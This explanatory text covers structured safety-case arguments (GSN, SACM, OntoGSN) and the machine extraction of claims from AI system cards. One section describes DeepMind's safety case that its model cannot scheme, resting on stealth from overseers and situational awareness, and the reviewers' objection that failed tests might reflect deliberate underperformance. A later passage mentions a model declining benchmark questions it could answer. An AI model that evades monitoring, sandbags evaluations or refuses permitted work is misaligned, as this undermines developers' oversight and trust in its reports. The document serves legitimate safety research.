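7. **Join the result to a larger argument.** The new structure fits beneath an existing goal, such as "All hazard integrity requirements are met", which in turn supports the claim that the system is acceptably safe.

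The example also shows that a goal's truth can depend on a context element, in this case the requirement specification. If the specification sets a limit of 1E-6 per hour, a rate of 1E-5 does not meet it and the goal in step 3 is false, even though every connection in the diagram follows the rules.

The working group recommends the bottom-up method only for people who have experience with GSN arguments, because it takes "considerable skill and intuition". In the top-down method, the author can use the parent goal to decide what to look for next. An author working bottom-up might start with a fault tree report, which supports dozens of true statements, most of them of no use to the argument. The author has to pick out the few that will combine into a useful claim several levels higher, and may need several attempts. Because the evidence already exists, the author seldom has a choice about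 how to divide the parent goal.

An author who knows which top goal the company wants can also easily read more into a report than it contains, or move to the top goal too quickly. The working group advises authors to let the argument develop naturally and to keep asking what makes the system safe, which may be a physical barrier that none of the available reports covers. The same difficulties arise when a language model turns a folder of test reports into claims.

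### When the evidence falls short

Authors working from the top down often find that the evidence they need is missing or does not fully cover the lowest claim. Suppose the inspector of the press looked at the cage around the motor and clutch but did not check the drive belts. The author should first look for more evidence, perhaps by asking the inspector to return. If that fails, the working group says the author must work out what the existing evidence supports and reword the lowest claim to match. In this example, the author would change "A safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts" to "A safety cage surrounds the motor and clutch".

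The author then has to revisit every goal that depends on the changed one. The goal above, that the press sufficiently mitigates the hazard of hands getting trapped in the drive machinery, no longer follows because belts can trap hands too. The author could narrow that goal to the motor and clutch, but then the argument would no longer address every identified hazard, and the top goal would lose its support. The author could also limit the top goal to a press with its belts disconnected, but a factory couldn't use such a press, so it may be better to extend the cage.

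The author has replaced a claim p with a weaker claim p′, meaning that p implies p′ but not the reverse. If the diagram originally showed (p ∧ q) ⇒ g, the author now needs to check whether (p′ ∧ q) ⇒ g also holds. For example, if the requirement allows one failure per 10,000 hours, the author can weaken "at most one failure per 100,000 hours" to "at most one per 20,000" and leave the goal above unchanged.

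Because one goal can support several parents, changing a claim at the bottom may affect distant parts of the diagram. Reviewers need to revisit every goal that has a chain of SupportedBy connections leading down to the changed claim. Software can list these goals, but a person still has to judge each step in the chain.

Evidence can fall short in less obvious ways. For example, it may describe an earlier version of the system or depend on assumptions that no longer hold. If an item of evidence is doubtful, the working group advises adding at least one more where possible. It also warns against making a claim so weak that it has almost no content. For instance, "Some hazards have been identified" is easy to support but adds little to a safety argument.

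### Jumping ahead and leaps of faith

"Jumping ahead" means starting with a top goal that is too specific. The working group gives the example "Interlocks fitted to machinery", where an interlock stops a machine from running while a guard is open. The reader cares more about whether the risk has fallen, so the top goal should be "Risk associated with hazard X has been reduced", with the interlocks further down. An argument that starts with the interlocks leaves out why they were the right way to deal with the hazard and whether they are enough.

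A "leap of faith" is a gap in the middle of an argument. The working group's example connects the top goal about the press directly to the claim about the cage. Both may be true, but a reader cannot see why a cage would make the whole press safe. The missing steps are the strategy of addressing every hazard and the goal about hands getting trapped in the drive machinery.

The gap can also lie between a goal and its evidence. If an author supports "Requirement 6.3 (Defence in Depth) has been met" with only the plant design, the reader has to search the design for the reason the requirement is met. Intermediate goals about the protection systems would explain this. An evidence assertion helps to expose this kind of gap, because the author must state what the document shows and can then see how far that is from the goal.

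### DeepMind's argument about scheming

In traditional engineering, engineers can often use the structure of the system to divide a high-level goal. Lee and colleagues explain that engineers build aircraft and power plants to precise specifications, so they can break a top claim into claims about components, processes and operating conditions. AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and cannot divide "the model is safe" into claims about parts with known functions. They need another way to connect the top goal to their tests.

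One candidate is an argument from inability. Evans, Kokotajlo, Bushnaq and colleagues (2024) sketched several such arguments about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A developer could argue that a system is incapable of scheming, or of causing harm by scheming.

In 2025 Google DeepMind published an argument of this type about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It depends on two abilities. Stealth is the ability to act without the people in charge noticing, and situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, including who is monitoring it, and its ability to use that knowledge. DeepMind tested both with proxy tasks, which are simplified tasks that stand in for the real thing. With some wording simplified, the argument looks like this:

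- An AI model in a given deployment could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned
  - To cause severe harm, a misaligned AI needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness
    - It needs top human-level stealth
      - Humans subject to default oversight cannot cause severe harm (evidence: "threat modelling and examples")
      - AI systems are similar to humans in the relevant ways
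      - Oversight of AI systems is at least as strong as oversight of humans
    - It needs basic situational awareness (evidence: expert consensus)
  - The model lacks top human-level stealth or basic situational awareness
    - It lacks top human-level stealth
      - The proxy tasks reflect the stealth that real-world scheming requires
      - The model performs worse than humans on the tasks (evidence: test results)
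    - It lacks basic situational awareness
      - A model that fails the proxy tasks lacks basic situational awareness
      - The model fails the tasks (evidence: test results)

Let H mean that the model can cause severe harm, S that it has the required stealth, and A that it has the required awareness. With ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or", the top of the argument is:

H ⇒ (S ∧ A)

¬S ∨ ¬A

Therefore ¬H

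This reasoning is valid because a model that lacks either ability cannot have both. Any fault must be in the two premises or in the meaning of the words.

### How the reviewers worked

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of the argument by people outside the company. Robin Bloomfield is one of the two developers of CAE. Six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They had experience in system safety, AI governance and machine learning, but some had never worked on a safety case.

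Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that the group would not settle on one view too early. Together, the reviewers then checked the logic claim by claim, modeled the system the argument seemed to describe, and worked out ways that system could cause harm. They also weighed the test results and built three arguments against DeepMind's conclusion. They recorded 20 specific objections as defeaters attached to individual claims. DeepMind had already noted 10 of these in its own paper.

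The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the bias of people who write their own safety cases. They judged the argument by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not establish whether DeepMind had used it for one or had meant it as research. Some of their complaints concern the conventions of CAE, but undefined terms and unsupported premises are problems in any notation.

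### The undefined top-level term

DeepMind's argument does not define "severe harm". In another paper, the company described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers needed a definition to continue, so they based one on a New York law and British government guidance: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

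The argument in the press example clarifies what "acceptably safe" means by addressing each hazard. DeepMind's argument does not do this for "severe harm". It uses the phrase again, still undefined, in the lower-level claim that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. Whether that claim is true depends on how severe a harm must be to count.

The scope was also unclear. "Internal deployment" could mean use within Google DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The paper's text discusses harm through scheming, but the top claim covers any severe harm from a misaligned model. The reviewers understood that DeepMind chose the broader wording on purpose, because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. That assumption makes the case depend even more on the claims about oversight.

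### A premise based on analogy

DeepMind's diagram gives "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers looked for this evidence and found only a short paragraph, in which DeepMind asserted that companies' oversight of employees has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company. DeepMind inferred that an AI under similar oversight would need the stealth of a highly skilled human. The reviewers called this "an intuitive analogy".

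In GSN terms, this is a leap of faith between a goal and a solution. An evidence assertion would have to state what the threat modeling found or what the examples showed, and the paper contains no such finding. The analogy also requires AI systems to be enough like employees. DeepMind itself had pointed out that AI systems may act faster than humans, have more opportunities to cause harm, and receive weaker oversight because strong oversight costs money, but it did not resolve these objections.

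The reviewers offered two main counterexamples in which people working under ordinary oversight caused enormous damage without hiding anything. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in Britain alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

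Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike failure met it, and one case is enough to refute the claim as DeepMind worded it. Neither case shows how much stealth a scheming AI would need, because both were accidents, and a company might catch deliberate sabotage that differs from an ordinary mistake. But the CrowdStrike failure makes it hard to maintain that a harmful change needs exceptional stealth to get past a company's checks.

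The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness. A model without situational awareness might still cause harm if its instructions already contain the information it needs. They recommended that DeepMind show that the model has neither ability. The first premise could then be weaker, H ⇒ (S ∨ A), but the tests would have to establish more, ¬S ∧ ¬A. This would still not cover three scenarios that the reviewers developed, in which an employee makes a mistake, such as giving an AI agent too much access, and the agent needs neither ability to cause severe harm. DeepMind could exclude those scenarios by limiting its top claim to scheming.

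### What the test results supported

The test results come closest to evidence assertions, and that part of the argument held up better. DeepMind separated the claim that the model did poorly on the tasks from the claim that the tasks measure the right ability, so a critic can accept one and dispute the other.

The reviewers asked how much more likely the results would be if a claim were true than if it were false. They gave verbal ratings because they considered exact probabilities too subjective. They rated the support as "moderate" for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only "weak" for the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use. The ratings for situational awareness followed the same pattern.

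The gap arises because poor results have several possible explanations. Nine of the 11 awareness tasks tested whether the model would realize that it had to change a configuration file. A model could fail them because it was bad at using the tools or because it deliberately underperformed. DeepMind also tested mainly the model itself, whereas a deployed system might have memory and additional tools. If DeepMind could not rule out these explanations, the method for weakening claims would reduce the lowest claim to "Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on these tasks". DeepMind would then have to revisit each goal above it, up to the claim that the model could not cause severe harm.

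DeepMind clarified what it meant by its top claim before the review began, and the reviewers gave the company a chance to comment on a draft. DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply.

### Rebuilding the argument

In August 2026, two of the reviewers tried to use DeepMind's argument as part of a larger one. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagined a company, RobotCorp, that makes robots to work alongside people and wants a Gemini 2.5 coding agent to write some of the robots' software.

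They replaced "severe harm" with a defined threshold: losses above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The top claim became that the probability of the agent causing such harm over the next three months is less than 1 in 10,000. They then divided that allowance among the causes of harm:

| Cause of harm | Maximum probability |
|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| Mistakes | 1 in 40,000 |
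| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 |

The three limits add up to 1 in 10,000, so the top claim follows if each lower claim is true and the categories cover every possible harm. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they have not justified the 1 in 10,000 figure. The numbers make the step between the goals easy to check, but the goals at the bottom still need separate evidence.

The team also withdrew the assumption that oversight works as well on AI as on human employees, because it contained no measurable quantity. They replaced it with a claim that RobotCorp's checks will catch at least a proportion E of harmful code changes before they enter the product. The claim specifies an attacker who writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer and can read the whole codebase, but cannot alter the systems that run the checks. In future versions, the team plans to remove the inability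 argument and rely on these checks and on physical limits built into the robots.

A real company could test the new claim by planting harmful changes and counting how many its checks catch. The count would provide an evidence assertion, such as "The checks caught 97 of 100 planted changes". Barrett and colleagues have not yet set a value for E, and they list the test results as evidence still to be gathered.

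## Storing claims and their connections as data

The rope-swing table has three columns, for an identifier, a claim and its support. A database with hundreds of claims about several versions of a system also has to record which version each claim is about, which page of which report supports it, and who wrote the claim.

A minimal record needs nine fields. The table below shows them for the evidence assertion (G12 here) that repaired the press argument. The report version, author and date are invented.

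| Field | Record for G12 | GSN counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | G12 | The element's identifier |
| Claim text | The inspector found a cage enclosing the motor, clutch and drive belts | The text in the rectangle |
| Type | Goal | The element's shape |
| Scope | The press at the Whatford plant | Context elements and InContextOf connections |
| Evidence | Inspection report, version 2, section 4.1 | A solution, with no separate place for the version or section |
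| Supporting claims | None | SupportedBy connections to other goals |
| Status | Asserted | Partial: for example, the hollow diamond for an undeveloped goal |
| Author | Language model, checked by a safety engineer | None |
| Date | November 12, 2026 | None |

A database that combines several arguments has to store each identifier with the name of its argument module. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) requires identifiers to be unique only within one module, so two modules of a large safety case can each contain a G1.

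A claim stored as a database row can easily lose its context. In a diagram, G12 inherits its context from G1, but a search that returns only G12's row leaves that context out. Copying the context into every row fixes this, but the copies become inconsistent once somebody edits one of them. It is safer to store each context element once and have software follow the connections upward to collect the ones that apply.

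The exact location of the evidence lets a reviewer check the claim without reading the whole report. A GSN author can write "section 4.1" inside the solution's circle, but a program cannot assume it will be there. If the location has its own field, software can also determine that a correction to section 6 of the report does not affect G12.

GSN has no place for a claim's author or date because they are not part of the argument. In a machine-generated database, they help people review it. An engineer who discovers that a language model has been misreading failure-rate tables first needs to find every claim the model wrote from such a table before the fix.

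### Why one "parent" column is not enough

Programmers often store a hierarchy by giving each row a "parent" column. In the press argument, the claim that a safety cage surrounds the drive machinery (G8) supports the claim that the press sufficiently mitigates the hazard of trapped hands (G3). If G8 also supported the claim that the press complies with British rules on work equipment (G5), a single parent column could record only one of these links. If the author adds a second copy of G8, somebody may later correct one copy and miss the other.

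A column that holds a list of parents would solve this problem, but it would still have no place for the step between the claims. In GSN, the two goals under G3 make one assertion together:

(G8 ∧ G9) ⇒ G3

G9 is the claim that the press halts safely if anyone tampers with the cage. A program can reconstruct the group of claims supporting G3 by collecting every row that lists G3 as a parent. But the author cannot record why G8 and G9 are enough together, or who decided that they were, because neither fact belongs to G8 or G9 alone. If somebody deletes G9, the remaining rows look like a finished argument that the cage is enough.

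A second table, with one row for each inference, solves this problem. The sample below adds two goals to the press argument. G13 is the claim that a press with a cage around its drive machinery satisfies the British rules on work equipment, and G14 is the claim that nobody has altered the cage since the inspection. To keep the table short, the sample gives strategy S2 only one goal, G5.

| Inference | Conclusion | Premises, all required | Reasoning | Assumption |
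|---|---|---|---|---|
| I1 | G1 | G2, G3, G4, G5 | S1 (hazards) for G2 to G4, S2 (compliance) for G5 | A1, under S1 only |
| I2 | G3 | G8, G9 | The cage keeps hands out, and the press stops if anyone tampers with it | None |
| I3 | G5 | G8, G13 | The press has the guard that satisfies the rules | None |
| I4 | G8 | G12, G14 | What the inspector found is still there | A2: The inspector identified the parts correctly |

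G8 is a premise of both I2 and I3, but it has only one row in the claim table. Each inference can have its own status, author and date, and a critic can object to I2 while accepting both of its premises. The database can block the deletion of G9 as long as I2 refers to it.

I1 covers both strategies in one row because GSN requires both. A cell with four identifiers is awkward to search, so a database designer would normally move the premises to a third table with one row for each premise of each inference. S1 and S2 can then label those rows, which also keeps A1 from applying to the compliance argument. The "supporting claims" field in the original record is now redundant, and software should compute it from the inference table so that the two always match. The same arrangement works for evidence, because GSN also treats several solutions under one goal as a single combination.

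### SACM and its typed objects

The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) already defines most of the format developers need for these tables. A metamodel specifies the types of object a model may contain and how they may connect. *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) explains why OMG created one for assurance cases. GSN and CAE began as notations for physical documents, which only named the other documents they relied on. Software cannot follow a name in a GSN circle to the test report or design model it refers to. SACM puts the argument, the artifacts (such as reports, designs and test results) and the definitions of terms in separate packages of one model.

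In OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM)* (2022), G8 would be a Claim. The inspection report would be an Artifact, with fields for its version and date. The Artifact could also have dated Events, such as a modification or a revocation, and a Resource that gives the file's address. An ArtifactReference lets the argument cite the report, as a solution does in GSN.

The connections are objects too. An AssertedInference connects claims to a claim, an AssertedEvidence connects artifact references to a claim, and an AssertedContext supplies context. Each has one or more sources, exactly one target and, optionally, an ArgumentReasoning object that explains the step, much as a GSN strategy does. I2 in the inference table would be a single AssertedInference with G8 and G9 as its sources and G3 as its target. OMG's list of open issues describes the link between ArgumentReasoning and AssertedInference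 as underspecified in version 2.3, so different tools may store strategies differently.

Every claim has one of six states:

| SACM state | Meaning | Closest GSN form |
|---|---|---|
| asserted | The default: the author makes the claim and is expected to support it | Goal |
| needsSupport | The author has yet to provide further argument or evidence | Undeveloped goal |
| assumed | The author takes the claim as true without supporting it | Assumption |
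| axiomatic | The author declares the claim true by its nature, so it needs no argument | Context that states a fact or definition |
| defeated | Counter-evidence or a counter-argument has defeated the claim | Goal with the "defeated" mark from GSN's extension for counter-arguments |
| asCited | The claim takes its state from another claim that it cites | Away goal, which repeats a goal from another module |

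SACM also classifies connections as assertions, so they can have the same states as claims. If a reviewer accepts that the press has a cage and a tamper switch but doubts that these are enough to protect hands, the author can set I2 to "needsSupport" and leave G8 and G9 as they are.

A single field cannot record every claim's status fully, because it holds only one of the six states at a time. Suppose a reviewer proves that the inspector mistook one part for another, so assumption A2 is false. When the author changes A2's state from "assumed" to "defeated", the database no longer shows that A2 was an assumption. SACM 2.3, which OMG published in October 2023 and still lists as the formal version, has this limitation. Its text, as reproduced in OMG's proposed amendment *Explicit subject*, keeps the same six states.

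Version 2.4 reached beta in September 2026. According to OMG's *Transformation from SACM 2.3 to SACM 2.4*, it shortens the list to asserted, assumed and axiomatic. Authors record separately whether an element needs development or has been defeated, so a claim can be both assumed and defeated. A new claim database should store these in separate columns for the same reason.

The beta also adds fields for the address of an external document and a reference to a particular part of it, both of which the record for G12 needs. A claim can also name its subject, which would be the inspection for G12 and the press for G8. Software could then separate evidence assertions from claims about the system without interpreting their wording, if whoever wrote the records filled in the subject field correctly.

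### The GSN metamodel

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group built its GSN metamodel by extending SACM and disabling the parts that GSN does not use. Goals, assumptions and justifications are special types of Claim. A context element that states a fact is an axiomatic claim, while one that refers to a document is an artifact reference. A program that converts GSN to SACM must therefore classify each context element from its text or have a person do it.

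The program also has to convert the states. In a GSN model every claim is "asserted", even an assumption, because the element's type already identifies it as an assumption. In SACM the type is just Claim, so the program has to change the state of each assumption to "assumed". Otherwise, A1 would become a claim that the author had failed to support. The working group gives this example but leaves the full conversion rules out of its specification.

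GSN and SACM also store connections in opposite directions. In GSN, the conclusion G3 is the source and the premise G8 is the target, whereas SACM makes the premise the source. A program that copied the two fields unchanged would make G3 a reason to believe G8. If SupportedBy also inherits SACM's limit of one target, G3 needs two SupportedBy objects, one for G8 and one for G9, and the program has to combine them into one AssertedInference.

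The claim's author and date are the hardest fields to store in a GSN model. SACM lets users attach extra fields, called tagged values, to any element, and these are the obvious place for both, but the GSN metamodel disables tagged values and notes. A developer using a strict GSN model would have to keep the author and date somewhere else, so it makes more sense to keep the full records in a database or a SACM model and produce the GSN model from them.

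Wei and colleagues use the implementation constraint, another SACM feature that the GSN metamodel disables, to store rules that software can run against engineering files. In a case study of an autonomous underwater vehicle, their prototype checked the assurance case together with the files it cited, and traced a changed file to the parts of the argument that depended on it.

### OntoGSN

OntoGSN, the ontology based on the GSN standard, stores an argument as three-part statements such as "G3 supportedBy G8". Software can search these statements with SPARQL, a standard query language for such data.

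To decide what the ontology had to support, Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues wrote 15 questions that assurance engineers, domain experts and auditors might ask, and a SPARQL query for each. One query finds bottom-level goals that have no solution. Another finds solutions that don't refer to any artifact, which would catch a circle labeled "Inspection report" with no file linked to it.

A third query searches for solutions added more than 180 days ago, treating a property called `published` as the date of a solution. But in the January 2026 revision of the ontology's documentation, Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues define `published` as a true-or-false property of a whole argument. Anyone who wants to find old evidence has to add a date field first.

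OntoGSN can also turn a connection into an object, so that a reviewer can mark the connection itself as doubtful. But it creates a separate object for each pair of elements. "G3 supportedBy G8" and "G3 supportedBy G9" become two objects, and neither represents the claim that G8 and G9 together are enough to support G3. Row I2 of the inference table represents that claim.

OntoGSN's rule for identifiers is stricter than the standard's. It marks any two elements with the same identifier as invalid, even when they are in different modules. A developer who loads two modules that each start with G1 would have to rename one of the goals or turn the rule off.

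### Finding every goal that depends on a withdrawn report

Suppose the inspection company withdraws its report on the press. A reviewer needs to know which goals depended on it. Wei and colleagues cite a study which found that practitioners mostly trace the effects of such changes by hand, sometimes without any record of what depends on what. With OntoGSN, the reviewer can run this query:

```
SELECT DISTINCT ?goal
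WHERE {
  ?solution gsn:refersTo press:InspectionReport .
  ?goal gsn:supportedBy+ ?solution .
  ?goal a gsn:Goal .
}
```

Words that begin with a question mark are blanks for the software to fill. The prefix `gsn:` marks terms from the ontology, and `press:` marks items in the press argument. (A working query needs two more lines to define these prefixes.)

The first line inside the braces finds Sn11, the solution that refers to the report. The plus sign in the second line means "follow one or more connections", so the software works upward from Sn11:

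1. G12, the claim about what the inspector found, is directly above Sn11.
2. G8, the claim that a cage surrounds the machinery, depends on G12.
3. G8 has two parents, so the search splits and reaches both G3, about trapped hands, and G5, about compliance.
4. The search reaches strategy S1 above G3 and strategy S2 above G5.
5. Both strategies lead to G1, the top goal.

The last line of the query keeps only goals, which removes S1 and S2. The query returns G12, G8, G3, G5 and G1. The reviewer can leave G2, G4, G9, G13 and G14 alone for now because they are not in the result.

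The five goals have lost support but have not become false, so the reviewer should be careful with OntoGSN's automatic rules. If the reviewer marks Sn11 as untrue, a rule marks G12 as untrue too, even though the company may have withdrawn the report over a missing signature. The ontology's "in doubt" flag fits better.

The rules also spread the effects unevenly. One rule makes an element invalid if some of its support is invalid and some is valid. This rule does not apply to an element whose only support is invalid, so S2 would stay valid even if G5, its only goal, became invalid. The query does not depend on these rules and finds every goal above the report.

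The query depends on the stored connections. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues do not check the text of the statements, so if a language model based a claim on the inspection report but recorded the wrong source, the query would miss that claim. The query would also miss a document that serves only as context. If the company withdrew the list of hazards that C4 refers to, the result would be empty, because `supportedBy` never leads to a context element. To find the affected goals, the reviewer would have to follow `inContextOf` to S1, then check G1 above it and everything below it.

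A search of the inference table follows the same route and also gives the reviewer the steps to re-examine, starting with I4, then I2 and I3, and finally I1. If a new inspection supports G12 as worded, the reviewer can attach the report and stop before I4.

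## How machines fill a claim database

Software can fill a claim database by converting records that engineers already keep, extracting claims from written documents, or starting from a top claim and working down to the evidence.

| Route | What goes in | What the software does | What comes out | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converting records | Hazard logs, requirements, test results | Maps each column to a field and links related items | Linked records, with claims written from templates | A template claims more than the record shows |
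| Extracting claims | Reports and other prose | Finds the sentences that make claims and restates them | Claims with their source locations | Claims lose their qualifiers or go missing |
| Working down | A top claim and a body of evidence | Divides the claim, then looks for evidence | A tree of claims with evidence attached | The parts don't add up to the whole, or the search misses evidence |

### Converting engineering records

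The Rapid Assurance Curation Kit (RACK) collects evidence about software from requirements tools, code repositories, system models and build systems. It combines them in a knowledge graph, a network of linked records. GE Aerospace and the software company Galois developed it, according to Vanderbilt University's *Now Available on the ARCOS Tool Portal*. ARCOS (Automated Rapid Certification of Software) is a program run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Three ARCOS teams produced evidence and three others built assurance cases from it, so they needed a common format. RACK works in five steps:

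1. The teams agree on a vocabulary. It defines types of record, such as requirements, tests and test results, and the permitted links between them. During ARCOS, one representative from each team met every two weeks to decide on changes.
2. An engineer writes a short script for each source, such as a folder of test files, to find the relevant items and save them in a spreadsheet format.
3. RACK loads the files. It looks up each item by its identifier and creates the item if it is new. By default, it rejects a link to an item that doesn't exist.
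4. RACK checks the complete data for gaps, for example requirements that have no passing test. It can't do this during loading, because a requirement's test may be in a file that it hasn't reached yet.
5. A matching tool looks for duplicates. One source may write "REQ-12" where another writes "Req 12". The tool scores the likely matches, and a person decides which ones to merge.

RACK can load 2.5 million three-part statements, like those in OntoGSN, in under 15 minutes. Mistakes in the last step, merging duplicate records, can mislead anyone who queries the data. If nobody merges "REQ-12" and "Req 12", the database contains a tested requirement and a duplicate that seems untested. Merging two different requirements makes a test of one appear to cover both. When merged records disagree, the merged copy keeps the value from the record the user chose as primary. The conflict remains in the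 original data, but a query of the merged copy won't find it.

RACK can store claims, and one ARCOS team used it to record claims about properties of software along with the raw evidence for them. But most engineering records are not worded as claims. Suppose the hazard log for the factory press contains this row:

| Hazard | Control | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands trapped by the drive machinery | Safety cage | Inspection 7 | Pass |

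A program can insert these values into a sentence template. One template might produce "Inspection 7 found the safety cage in place", which is a reasonable evidence assertion if "Pass" means the inspector found the cage. Another might produce "The safety cage sufficiently mitigates the hazard of hands trapped by the drive machinery", which is a high-level goal that the row doesn't establish. If the log has 400 rows, the second template will produce 400 claims with the same flaw.

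Software can confirm that a test is linked to a requirement and that the test passed. Somebody still has to read both to see whether the test covers everything the requirement demands.

### Reading the GPT-5 system card by hand

AI developers publish many of their safety claims in system cards, documents that describe a model, the product around it and the results of safety tests. System cards are mostly prose, with few tables to convert into database fields, so the reader has to decide which sentences make claims, what those claims mean and what supports them.

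Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues did this by hand in *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, using the card of about 60 pages that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. Two annotators, one with expertise in AI safety and the other in machine learning, collected the claims. They then reviewed them with a third expert, who specialized in requirements and safety-critical systems, in about ten hours of meetings over three weeks. They found 74 claims and worked backward from these to 22 requirements that OpenAI seemed to be trying to meet.

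The team avoided automation because they considered it prone to inventing content, hard to explain and often too coarse. They did not compare their results with a language model's, so the study doesn't show that a model would have done worse. The work involved a lot of interpretation. For example, the annotators had to decide whether a test for biased answers was relevant to the requirement that GPT-5 deceive users less often than earlier models. OpenAI's card defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. The annotators concluded that an answer could be biased without being deceptive, so they did not link the test to the requirement. They also had to define other terms themselves, including "safeguard" and "violent attack", and different definitions could have produced different links.

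Of the 74 claims, 29 were relevant to one requirement, that GPT-5 have little or no chemical or biological capability and no more than earlier models. The card did not define fairness, and only one claim supported the requirement that GPT-5 be fair. That claim reported results from a bias benchmark called BBQ.

An argument with many claims is not necessarily strong. When Khuu and colleagues drew the argument about chemical and biological capabilities as a diagram, half of the evidence concerned OpenAI's safeguards, so much of the support would be lost if those safeguards failed. The diagram also showed that OpenAI had assessed biological capabilities more thoroughly than chemical ones, although the card discusses them together.

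One of the 22 requirements was to continue research into users' emotional dependence on the model. This is a plan, and the team found no evidence for it in the card.

### Letting software propose the claims

People and software can also share the work. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) collected claims from the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on three subjects: mental health and self-harm, violent or otherwise harmful content, and bias. A program compared section titles with descriptions of these subjects, then used mostly grammatical rules to pick out possible claims. Three people judged each possible claim against written criteria, one of which excluded statements about the future.

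The program selected 10 of the 15 relevant sections and proposed 178 statements. The annotators accepted 56 of them as real claims and rejected about two statements for each one they accepted. Moshood and colleagues did not fully measure how many claims the program missed in the sections it read.

The annotators agreed closely on what counted as a claim, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). Written criteria can therefore make people's decisions consistent, but another team may choose different criteria. Moshood and colleagues counted descriptions of a model's training as claims, while Khuu and colleagues looked for statements about capabilities and mitigated threats. A count of claims is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the definition used.

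Only 29 of the 56 claims could be tested by sending prompts to the model. Most of the others concerned internal behavior or evaluations that an outsider could not repeat. In a claim database, those claims would have to rely on the developer's own account.

Even careful annotators can lose the context of a claim. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to answer questions from the BBQ benchmark that it had enough information to answer, but that this did not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs. The annotators read the second part as a general claim about the model and counted a response listing racial slurs as a counterexample. That response was a failure of the model's safeguards, but it does not contradict the claim, which was only about the model declining to answer benchmark questions.

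### Four extraction errors in one sentence

A language model can do the whole extraction if its instructions are specific enough. The prompt in *FactReview* (2026), a system for reviewing scientific papers, covers much of what a claim record needs. The model must split statements whose parts require different evidence, merge repetitions and keep the conditions that limit a claim. It must also return each claim's source location and a stable identifier, and must not infer results absent from the paper.

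These instructions address common mistakes. Take an invented sentence from a system card:

> In English-language tests, the filter blocked 94% of requests for weapons advice and 88% of requests for malware (Test Report 12), and we will extend it to other languages by June.

Suppose that Test Report 12 covers only the malware tests. A model could then make at least four errors:

| Error | Faulty record | Consequence |
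|---|---|---|
| Two claims merged | In English-language tests, the filter blocked 94% of weapons requests and 88% of malware requests | A reviewer who confirms one figure may mark both as supported |
| Qualifier lost | The filter blocks 94% of requests for weapons advice | The claim now appears to cover every language |
| Plan recorded as a result | The filter works in other languages | The database reports something that nobody has done |
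| Citation does not support the claim | In English-language tests, the filter blocked 94% of weapons requests. Evidence: Test Report 12 | The claim appears to have evidence but has none |

A correct extraction would produce two claims about results. The malware claim would cite Test Report 12, and the weapons claim would have an empty evidence field. Both would keep the words "in English-language tests". The plan could go in a separate table.

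Grammatical rules alone would not prevent all of these errors. The program that Moshood and colleagues used splits a compound sentence only where the new part has its own subject. It would separate "we will extend it" from the rest but leave the two percentages together.

*MedRAGChecker* (2026) counted similar errors in 50 sets of medical claims extracted by a small model that had learned from a larger one. Eight sets contained merged claims, 12 split one fact into redundant claims, and three included a claim that was not in the original text. Splitting did little harm there, because the researchers could still check each piece. In a safety case, though, two versions of the same fact could look like independent support.

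*TriQua* (2026) is a method that stores each qualifier with the statement it limits. In tests, the model more often mistakenly attached qualifiers to one another when sentences were longer and more abstract.

Models also add conclusions that are not in the source. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) had four language models restate opinions from a public consultation, then examined 100 restatements that annotators had corrected. In 72% of the errors, the model had added analysis or a conclusion, even when instructed not to. A model that did this with the invented sentence might add "The filter is effective", which is the kind of claim a safety case author hopes to find.

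Unsupported citations are difficult to catch automatically. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) compares two ways of checking whether numbers in papers written by AI agents can be traced to their sources. A strict rule-based program certified only about a third of the traceable numbers. A language model recognized 97% of them in a test set, but about one in nine of the numbers it accepted was not traceable. When both methods accepted a number, they were right in 51 of 52 cases. A developer could approve the claims that both methods accept and send the rest to a person.

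### How accurately language models extract claims

Most available measurements come from documents other than AI safety cases. *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026) had three language models vote on whether each of 294 sentences from scholarly papers contained a claim. The majority vote was right for 264 sentences (90%). But one model, Qwen, found only 42% of the claims in abstracts and conclusions, compared with 76% in the results and later sections. Authors usually put their main findings in the abstract and conclusion, so a database filled by Qwen alone could miss the most important claims.

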